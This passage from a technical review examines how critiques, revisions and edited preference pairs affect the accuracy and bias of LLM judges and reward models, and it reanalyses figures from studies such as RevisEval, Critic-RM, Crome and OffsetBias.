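Most of EnGRICH's gain also depends on more than the human critiques. During the judge's training, the checklist writer keeps learning from the verdict labels of all 60,000 pairs. When the researchers instead froze the checklist writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the Gemma judge's average accuracy was 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% from training on verdicts alone. When they used checklists only for the pairs with human critiques, accuracy matched that 67.4%. Some of the gain may also come from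 Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model that turned the human critiques into checklists. The human critiques did contribute, because accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of critiques from 0 to 12,000 without changing the pairs or labels.

The bonus for matching the checklist had a clearer effect on the judge's reasons. With the bonus, 17.1% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 25.8% without it. When two other models used the judges' critiques to revise answers, critiques from the Qwen version also led to larger improvements than those from the other trained judges.

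### Judging against generating

When one model learns both to judge answers and to improve them, the two tasks interfere with each other during training. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Reward Scoring* using PrefMind, a method for questions about images. PrefMind trains two copies of the same model, a generator and a judge, on pairs of answers labelled with human preferences.

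The judge first compares the two answers. The generator reads the judge's critique and gives its own verdict with feedback, and the judge then decides again. Human labels determine the rewards for all three verdicts. If the generator's verdict and the judge's second verdict are both right, the generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. The judge compares the improved version with the original in random order, without knowing which is new, and its choice becomes the generator's reward. This prevents the judge from favoring an answer because of its newness or position, though not because of its style.

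A weight sets how much of the generator's loss comes from writing answers instead of judging them. When the researchers lowered it from 0.75 to 0.5 in the 4-billion-parameter version, the generator's verdict accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but its answers improved less. Some of this may be chance, because the judge's first verdicts also became 1.3 points more accurate, even though the weight isn't part of the judge's loss and could affect it only indirectly.

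At this size, models trained with GRPO or PPO, another common algorithm, gave more accurate verdicts than PrefMind's generator. But PrefMind raised the average score for written answers by 2.4 points, while PPO raised it by 1.1 and GRPO lowered it by 0.4. A single model that alternated between judging and generating judged almost as well as the separate models (72.5% and 74.8% in its two roles, compared with 72.7% and 76.9%), but its answers improved by only 0.4 points. The separate models have twice as many parameters between them, which may explain part of the difference.

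Discussion didn't reliably help the judge either. During training, its second verdicts were less accurate than its first because the generator's feedback sometimes led it to change a correct verdict.

Zou and colleagues also trained a version in which the generator answers without seeing the preferred answer or the discussion. If practice at improving an existing answer helped a model to judge answers, this version should have given worse verdicts. Without this practice, the generator's accuracy was 64.8% at 2 billion parameters, compared with 64.5% with it, and 72.2% at 4 billion, compared with 72.6%. At 8 billion, both the generator and the judge were more accurate without the practice.

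## Writing the critique or correction before the verdict

A judge can also use a correction without having been trained on any. It first writes a good answer, then compares the original with it. The correction is in the judge's context when it gives its verdict, so the weights don't have to change.

In an older version of this idea, the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as a reference. On open questions, a good answer can then look bad just because it differs from the reference. A revision of the answer being judged should instead keep what was already good, so that the remaining differences indicate flaws.

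### RevisEval

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REVISEVAL*, turned this into a two-step method. For an answer *y* to a question *x*, with grading criteria *a*, a reviser *R* writes a reference

*r* = *R*(*y* | *x*, *a*),

and the judge *F* then gives the verdict

*s* = *F*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *r*).

The reviser is instructed to return an answer unchanged if it is already good enough. To compare two answers, the method randomly picks one to revise and shows the reviser the other as guidance, with a warning that it may not be any better. The researchers also tried revising both answers into one text, which combined them illogically, and revising each separately, which favored the answer that the reference came from.

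The table compares GPT-4, used with prompts alone, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained as a judge for the study. It shows how often each chose the answer that people preferred. LLMBar includes many answers that look good but don't follow the instructions.

| Judge | Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
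| GPT-4 | Its own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4 | Its own revision | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Trained Llama | None | 67.4% | 61.1% | 51.1% | 59.9% |
| Trained Llama | Its own answer | 74.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Trained Llama | Its own revision | 75.2% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| Trained Llama | GPT-4's answer | 78.0% | 65.5% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| Trained Llama | GPT-4's revision | 79.3% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 70.4% |

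(The paper prints an average of 78.1% for GPT-4 with revisions, but the three scores average 78.3%.)

Using revisions as references raised GPT-4's score by 3.4 points over judging without a reference and by 1.9 points over using a fixed reference answer. On AlpacaFarm, the fixed answer hurt performance and the revision improved it, though a 2-point gain there amounts to only 10 of 501 pairs. On LLMBar, the fixed answer was slightly better, probably because most of LLMBar's instructions have one correct response.

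The contrast is sharper for story endings, where the fixed references were written by people. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings was 0.238 without a reference, 0.176 with a human-written ending and 0.251 with a revision. Even a good reference ending is little help in grading one with a different plot, for example if the boy chokes on his apple in the reference but drops it in the ending being graded.

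When a judge compares two answers, the revision may already contain most of the verdict, because the reviser sees both answers and in effect judges them when it decides what to keep from each. Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained Llama judge with BLEU, which only counts shared words, and chose whichever answer was closer to the Llama reviser's text. This was right 60.0% of the time, about as often as the trained judge without a reference.

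### Trained judges, position bias and cost

The trained Llama judge gained 6.0 points from revisions and GPT-4 gained 3.4, but nearly all of Llama's gain came from having a reference of any kind. Its own revisions beat its own fixed answers by only 0.8 points. That lead is doubtful, because another table in the paper puts the same judge's average with its own revisions at 63.6%, below the 65.1% for fixed answers. GPT-4's revisions helped the Llama judge much more than its own did, so a good part of the benefit came from GPT-4's knowledge.

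Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found much the same with fixed references. Eleven open models, used as judges without training, averaged 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with their own answers and 74.0% with GPT-4o's. More explicit instructions for using GPT-4o's answers raised the last figure to 79.1%, while the researchers' own instructions without a reference gave 73.7%. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own answers under the standard instructions (86.3% with them, 86.9% without). Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a small judge with high-quality references agreed with people more than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

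References also reduce position bias. The next table shows how often the RevisEval judges changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

| Judge | Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 10.3% | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 | Fixed answer | 6.5% | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4 | Revision | 5.9% | 19.9% | 7.9% |
| Trained Llama | None | 49.1% | 61.1% | 44.6% |
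| Trained Llama | Fixed answer | 22.8% | 34.1% | 32.5% |
| Trained Llama | Revision | 20.5% | 30.1% | 30.3% |

Revisions gave the most consistent verdicts in every column, although the improvement was negligible for GPT-4 on AlpacaFarm. A judge choosing at random would change its choice half the time, so the trained Llama without a reference was mostly choosing by position on AlpacaFarm. This weak baseline may be why references helped it so much.

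The method needs two model calls per verdict instead of one. To check whether the extra computation explained the gains, Zhang and colleagues had the judges vote three times without a reference. GPT-4 was still 1.0 to 4.1 points less accurate with three votes than with one verdict and a revision, and voting made the Llama judge worse on two of the three benchmarks. A fixed reference answer also takes two calls the first time, but it can be reused for every later answer to the same question. Each new answer needs its own revision, so the method takes many more calls when a developer has to score many answers to each question.

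### How a revision can correct or mislead a verdict

One of the AlpacaFarm instructions was to classify the words "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. The first answer was "Happy -> Emotions" and the second was "Emotions". Without a reference, GPT-4 chose the first answer because it seemed clearer. With its own fixed answer as the reference, which called the two words synonyms, GPT-4 criticized both answers for not mentioning synonyms and again chose the first. When the reference was the reviser's text, which was just "Emotions", GPT-4 cited the first answer's omission of "Joyful" and switched to the second, which people had also preferred.

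A wrong revision can do the opposite. In an example from Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and bakes 5 into a pie. He has 20 ÷ 2 + 12 − 5 = 17 left. Suppose that an answer correctly says 17, but the judge halves the apples after the purchase when it revises the answer:

(20 + 12) ÷ 2 − 5 = 11.

The judge then compares 17 with its revised answer of 11 and rejects 17, which is correct. It would also approve a wrong answer of 11. Without the revision, it might have followed the original steps and found no errors.

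Zhang and colleagues argue that a failed revision does little harm in comparisons. If the reviser leaves an error in place, the reference resembles both answers about equally, and the judge does no worse than it would without the reference. This argument doesn't cover errors that the reviser introduces, like the 11 apples.

Lin and colleagues tested judges that use their own answers as references, which carries a similar risk. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, this method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly themselves. Across their tests, it raised the correlation between solving a question correctly and correctly judging an answer to it by about 0.35.

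Suppose a judge solves 60% of questions correctly and approves only answers that match its own solution. When its solution is wrong, it matches a wrong answer 20% of the time. The judge then approves only 60% of right answers, but rejects 60% + 40% × 0.8 = 92% of wrong ones. Revising the given answer instead of solving afresh probably shifts the errors toward approving wrong answers, because revisers tend to copy. If the reviser returns a wrong answer unchanged, the answer matches the judge's reference and the judge is likely to approve it.

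On very hard questions, using fresh solutions as references clearly made the judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. GPT-4o chose the right one 69.4% of the time without a reference, 60.3% with its own answer as the reference and 70.9% with a revision. The reviser could copy from the right answer in the pair, an advantage that is missing when a judge sees only one answer.

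A correct reference helps only if the judge grades against it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different names and found that even strong judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the new reference. The judges' prior knowledge was correct in that test, but a judge with a false belief could presumably disregard a good correction in the same way.

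### Reward models that read a critique first

Critiques can also help when a model is judging. Conventional reward models score an answer without a critique. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) added another model's critique to the reward model's input in both training and testing. They added a margin to the loss used for the HelpSteer3 reward model, so the preferred answer's score has to lead by more when the human preference was stronger.

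The models were trained on 5,000 human comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the starting point, average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories was 49.7% without critiques and 58.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo. With a 35-billion-parameter model, it rose from 56.5% to 68.0%. Poor critiques were worse than none. Critiques by a small Llama 2 chat model lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.7% to 47.0%.

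Critiques helped less when the reward model had trained on more preference data. A third starting model, which had already trained on preferences, scored 69.5% without critiques. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this to 70.4%, while those of the other five critics lowered it to between 61% and 66%. In a separate test, reward models trained on 200,000 comparisons did about equally well with or without critiques from Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model.

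To test whether the reward model was only relying on the critic's knowledge, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score the answers directly from 0 to 10. On the reasoning questions, it gave the better answer a higher score only 6.7% of the time, while the first two reward models reached 69.9% and 81.4% when given its critiques. The researchers conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge.

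The control is weaker than it looks. Command R+ scored 6.7%, far below chance, most likely because it gave both answers the same score and ties counted as failures. A reward model's scores are continuous, so they almost never tie. On the easier chat questions, Command R+ alone did better than either reward model did with Command R+'s critiques. Asking Command R+ to choose between the two answers would have been a fairer test of its ability to judge them.

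A reward model can also write the critique itself. Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models*, reported that such models beat conventional reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, introduced Critic-RM, which doesn't need the stronger teacher model that such methods usually rely on. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the one people preferred has the higher average score. The model then either ranks the critiques and keeps the best two, or writes summaries of them.

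The same model trains on these critiques in a first pass over the data, then gradually shifts to predicting preferences in a second pass. When it judges a new answer, it writes a critique and then gives a score.

| Reward model, trained on the same preferences | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| No critiques | 86.4% |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 87.3% |
| Ankner and colleagues' method | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM with summarized critiques | 89.6% |
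| Critic-RM with ranked critiques | 90.5% |

The two versions of Critic-RM gained 3.2 and 4.1 points over the model without critiques. (The paper's "3.7%-4.7%" is a relative improvement.) Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%, while accuracy on easy chat questions did not improve. Critic-RM also beat the model without critiques on three benchmarks from other sources.

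These results can't be due to a stronger teacher, because the model wrote its own critiques. Some of them might be due to extra training, since the first pass is entirely critique writing. The researchers used only one base model. Each score also takes longer because the model has to write a critique first.

### Help at judging time and help from training

None of this shows that training on corrections would improve a judge that gives its verdict straight away. GPT-4's gain in RevisEval comes from having the revision in its input, and the model itself doesn't change. In one example from the paper, an answer converts 15°C to 77°F and the reviser changes it to 59°F. The judge then only has to compare two numbers, but without the revision it would have to work out the conversion itself.

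Researchers can measure how much a correction helps at judging time by testing one judge with and without a correction in its input. The five-judge experiment outlined earlier would measure how much the training helps, as long as the judges give their verdicts before writing any critique or correction.

| | Verdict given immediately | Critique or correction comes first |
|---|---|---|
| No training on critiques or corrections | GPT-4 without a reference; conventional reward models | GPT-4 with RevisEval |
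| Training with critiques or corrections | Not tested in these studies | Trained Llama with RevisEval; Critic-RM |

RevisEval with GPT-4 stays within the top row, so its whole gain comes from help at judging time. The trained judges differ from their baselines in both respects. Critic-RM was trained on critiques and also writes one before every score, so either could be responsible for its 4.1-point gain. It was never trained on corrections. The Llama judge in RevisEval was trained with revisions, but only as text to read, and a separately trained copy of the model learned to write them.

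The empty cell matters most for judges that put the score first, like CriticGen, and for anyone who wants to avoid generating a revision for every verdict.

To fill the cell fairly, Critic-RM would need some training records without critiques, as the FARE judges had. It learned to score only answers that came with a critique, so stopping it from writing one would not be a fair comparison. Another option would be to run RevisEval over a large set of answers and train a judge on the resulting verdicts alone. Any improvement in that judge would come from better labels. Researchers would still need the five-judge experiment to find out whether the text of the corrections adds anything.

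## Bias, unfamiliar tasks and false corrections

A judge can do well on familiar data by using shortcuts, such as preferring longer answers, and then choose a wrong answer because it has the right style. *RevisEval* reduced one such bias by giving the judge a revision to read. Training on corrections might also reduce bias, even if the judge never writes one. Developers pair a flawed answer with its correction and train a reward model to score the correction higher.

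### Pairs that differ only in the flaw

The flawed bakery answer and its correction have the same length, format and tone. They differ only in their numbers, 170 and 40 versus 180 and 50, so the correction must be better because of its numbers.

A simplified reward model shows why this helps. Suppose it scores an answer as

*r* = *aq* + *bℓ*,

where *q* is correctness, *ℓ* is length, and training sets the weights *a* and *b*. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, *a*Δ*q* + *b*Δ*ℓ*. In ordinary preference data the better answer is often longer, so training can lower the loss by raising either weight. In the bakery pair Δ*ℓ* is zero, which leaves only *a*.

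By the same formula, a pair with Δ*ℓ* equal to zero also does nothing to reduce a length bias that the model already has. If corrections are usually longer than the originals, training on the pairs teaches the model that bias. The HelpSteer3 edits carry this risk, since the good edits lengthened answers on average and the bad ones shortened them. Style can cause a similar bias. GPT-5 wrote the refined answers in CriticGen's training data, so a reward model trained to prefer them could learn to recognize GPT-5's phrasing.

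False corrections are also more harmful in such pairs. If someone wrongly changes 180 to 170, that error is the only thing the reward model can learn from.

### Reward models trained on edited pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested edited pairs with a method called Crome. They started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time, so the training set contains both corrections and planted errors.

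Rewriting usually changes other things too. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example. The researchers therefore added neutral pairs, in which two answers appear under an unrelated question and count as a tie. If the question is about the capital of Peru, neither bakery answer is any use, and a reward model that still prefers the longer one has a length bias. With Δ as the difference in scores, the loss for a tie is

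−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ is zero. Neutral pairs can thus reduce a bias that edited pairs leave alone.

The table shows accuracy for a model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. reWordBench changes RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that should not affect the verdict, for example by adding typos or irrelevant text.

| Training data | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
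|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Original pairs and RRM's additions | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Original pairs and Crome's additions | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

RRM, an earlier method, pairs existing answers with other questions. It adds about as much data as Crome does, so extra data is unlikely to explain Crome's lead of 5.3 points on RewardBench and 8.0 on reWordBench. Crome did slightly worse on familiar data, as would be expected if it relied less on shortcuts that work there.

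Other results fit this explanation less well. If Crome removes stylistic shortcuts, its gains should be largest in RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which contains many wrong answers written in an appealing style. Crome beat RRM there by only 1.3 points. Across three base models and two types of reward model, it beat RRM there in three comparisons and lost in the other three. Its large gains were in safety and reasoning.

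Some of Crome's lead over RRM also comes from the editing model's knowledge, since Crome adds new text written by Gemini while RRM reuses existing answers. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did the editing, the lead shrank to 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench.

Edited pairs without neutral pairs did worse than every version that included some kind of neutral pair. This agrees with the formula, in which edits alone don't remove an existing bias.

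Crome doesn't fully protect against misleading answers either. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma answer harmful requests and used each reward model to pick the best of several answers. When Crome picked, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.2% with 2 candidates to 39.4% with 32. With RRM, it rose from 32.5% to 41.7%, so Crome only slowed the increase.

Crome's method for choosing training pairs may also let in false corrections. It keeps an edited pair only if a reward model trained on the original data predicts the pair's label with low confidence or predicts a different one. This selects hard examples, but the model's prediction should also differ from the label when the label is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are false, and the filter keeps 80% of the false ones and 20% of the sound ones. It would keep 40 false and 190 sound pairs, raising the share of false pairs from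 5% to 17%. The researchers also verify edits, which should keep the initial number of false ones low.

These reward models write neither critiques nor corrections. Any benefit comes from seeing the two versions of an answer in contrast.

### Wrong answers in a better style

In the earlier *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) gave the wrong answer the more appealing style, rather than making the two answers alike, so that a judge relying on style would choose incorrectly.

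In 3,062 pairs, the bad answer is GPT-4's response to a slightly different question, and the good one is a plainer answer to the right question, taken from a weaker model or an existing data set. In another 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote the bad answer with a deliberate error, such as a false fact or an omission. The good answers in these pairs came from existing data sets, so they are not corrections of the bad ones.

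The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 ordinary preference records, with and without these pairs. They also built EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 test cases for six biases.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench, all cases | 51.2% | 66.3% | 85.0% |
| EvalBiasBench, incomplete requests | 61.5% | 34.6% | 92.3% |
| LLMBar | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |
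| Same choice after swapping the answers | 64.9% | 79.5% | 89.0% |

OffsetBias added only 3% more data, so the gains must come from what the pairs contain. Ordinary data made the judge much worse at evaluating answers to incomplete requests, such as a request to summarize an article the user forgot to attach. The good answer asks for the article, and the bad answer summarizes an invented one.

Some kinds of pair help across more benchmarks than others. Leaving out the off-topic pairs lowered accuracy on LLMBar from 81.4% to 67.2% (averaged over cases, not categories), but by less than half a point on two other benchmarks. The wrong answers in part of LLMBar were created by the same method as those in the off-topic pairs. Leaving out the pairs with deliberate errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the model learns something more general from them.

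Park and colleagues acknowledge that pairs like these could also create the opposite bias. GPT-4 wrote most of the bad answers, so a judge could learn to distrust GPT-4's style. When they used OffsetBias to improve an existing reward model, the model's overall score on EvalBiasBench rose from 71.3% to 77.5%. But on cases where a familiar saying or fact is the wrong answer, its score fell from 11 of 12 to 7 of 12.

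### Why judges without explanations lead on EvalBiasBench

In the SFR-Judge paper, Wang and colleagues used EvalBiasBench to compare their judges with others that give verdicts without explanations. The last two columns below convert the paper's percentages into numbers of cases.

| Judge | Trained to explain its verdicts | Accuracy | Incomplete requests, of 13 | Other cases, of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
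| Skywork-Critic-70B | No | 92.5% | 13 | 61 |
| OffsetBias-8B | No | 87.5% | 12 | 58 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | Yes | 85.0% | 5 | 63 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | Yes | 85.0% | 7 | 61 |

The accuracy column is weak evidence that explanations make a judge more biased. OffsetBias-8B beat the SFR judges by only two cases, and Skywork-Critic-70B's whole lead over SFR-Judge-70B came from incomplete requests. SFR-Judge-70B got two more of the remaining cases right. It was also more consistent on other benchmarks when the order of the answers changed, making the same choice 91.4% of the time, compared with 89.2% for Skywork-Critic-70B and 81.6% for OffsetBias-8B.

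The judges' training data also differed in ways that matter for this test. According to SkyworkAI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models*, its judges trained on part of OffsetBias, on good answers with subtle planted errors, and on answers to similar but different questions. The last two are close to the two methods behind OffsetBias, whose creators also wrote EvalBiasBench. Wang and colleagues themselves note that Skywork's methods resemble the benchmark's.

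The SFR judges also trained on OffsetBias, but along with many other data sets and tasks. They used DPO, while SkyworkAI used ordinary instruction tuning. Skywork's data included a few hundred human scores with reasons, so "without explanations" describes the judge's output better than its training. With so many differences, we can't tell from the ranking how critiques affect bias, let alone how corrections do.

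A fairer test would train the same model twice on the same pairs, once with critiques and once without. Wang and colleagues tested their finished judges with critiques turned off, but report only averages over all seven comparison benchmarks, which hide any effect on bias.

### Errors in a model's own text

A judge that writes corrections also has to notice when its own correction is wrong. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own text. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The blind spot is

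1 − *A*ₒ/*A*ᵤ,

where *A*ₒ is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own reply, and *A*ᵤ is the share when the error is in the user's message. Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A model that recovered from 60% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

The models had not written these errors in either condition, so the difference comes from the error's place in the conversation. A judge grading its own answer normally receives that answer in the user's message, so this blind spot shouldn't affect it until it begins to reply. If a judge then writes a false correction and compares the answer with it, the mistake is in the judge's own text, where the judge is least likely to detect it. This is another risk of putting the correction before the verdict.

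Errors that models make naturally are a more serious problem for a judge that grades its own model family. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and moved them to the user's message, where the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an error out of the model's own text therefore helps little if the model finds the error plausible or lacks the knowledge to recognize it. Models from the same family probably share many of these weaknesses.

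The experiment doesn't measure how much worse a judge is at grading answers from its own model family. The models were answering questions, not grading, and an explicit request to look for errors might have helped them. The experiment also didn't compare these results with how well the models caught natural errors by other families. Developers can measure any gap by reporting a judge's accuracy separately for answers from its own family.

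Tsui cut the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B by 76.0% by fine-tuning it on 5,306 reasoning traces that contain mistakes and corrections. The model improved on mathematical tests even though more than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models already had much of the ability they needed to correct errors. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, so newer judges of this kind should be less affected.

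It isn't clear that correction data for judges would have the same effect. In Tsui's traces, the model's own text contains both the mistake and the correction. In a judge's training record, the flawed answer is usually in the input, so the judge doesn't practice correcting something it has just written.

### Judges that can't see the whole task

A judge can also produce false corrections because it lacks information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied what happens when a model revises its answers using reports from such a judge. Their main test was IFEval, whose prompts include requirements, such as a word limit, that a program can check. The 1,080 answers had to meet 1,664 requirements in total, and met about 84% of them before revision.

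One judge saw the answer but not the instructions. When the model revised using this judge's reports, it fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that had been met, and the share of requirements met fell by 14.5 percentage points. When told to revise without a report, it fixed 98 and broke 56, and the share rose by 2.5 points. The reports hardly changed the share of unmet requirements the model fixed (about 34%, compared with 37% without a report), but they raised the share of met requirements it broke from 4% to 24%.

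The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken requirements as unmet. The other 146 were broken as a side effect of edits to something else. Over successive rounds on a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but many hide part of it, such as the system prompt containing a company's rules. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by showing the judge the user's request without the requirements on format, length and wording. Revising answers based on the judge's reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 points, while revising the same answers without a report raised it by 5.9 points.

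The next table shows the change in percentage points after one revision on three data sets. The missing context was the instructions in IFEval (the same 300 answers), the source text for the questions in HaluEval, and the problem itself in GSM8K.

| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Gemini judge without the context | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
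| Gemini judge with the context | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge without the context | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 judge with the context | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |

Without the context, both judges made the answers worse on all three data sets, although the losses on GSM8K could be due to chance. The Gemini judge's report was clearly worse than no report only on IFEval. On GSM8K, telling the model to revise without giving a reason did by far the most damage, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. A judge's report can therefore look helpful there just because it prevents some needless changes.

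Even with the context, the Gemini judge's feedback made the GSM8K answers slightly worse, while the Haiku judge's feedback improved all three sets. More text can also hurt. In a separate test on news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. Fixed references caused similar problems with story endings in *RevisEval*, where revisions of the ending itself worked better.

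None of these judges had trained on correction data, but the results suggest one way such training could go wrong. Suppose a teacher model corrects answers using a company's rules, and developers then leave the rules out of the judge's input. The judge can't learn to check the rules, so it learns to guess which answers break them. SCRIT also removes the reference solution before training, but the judge can still work out the error from the problem. When the judge can't work out the missing information, the training target should be a request for it. SFR-Judge-70B often failed to prefer answers of this kind on incomplete requests.
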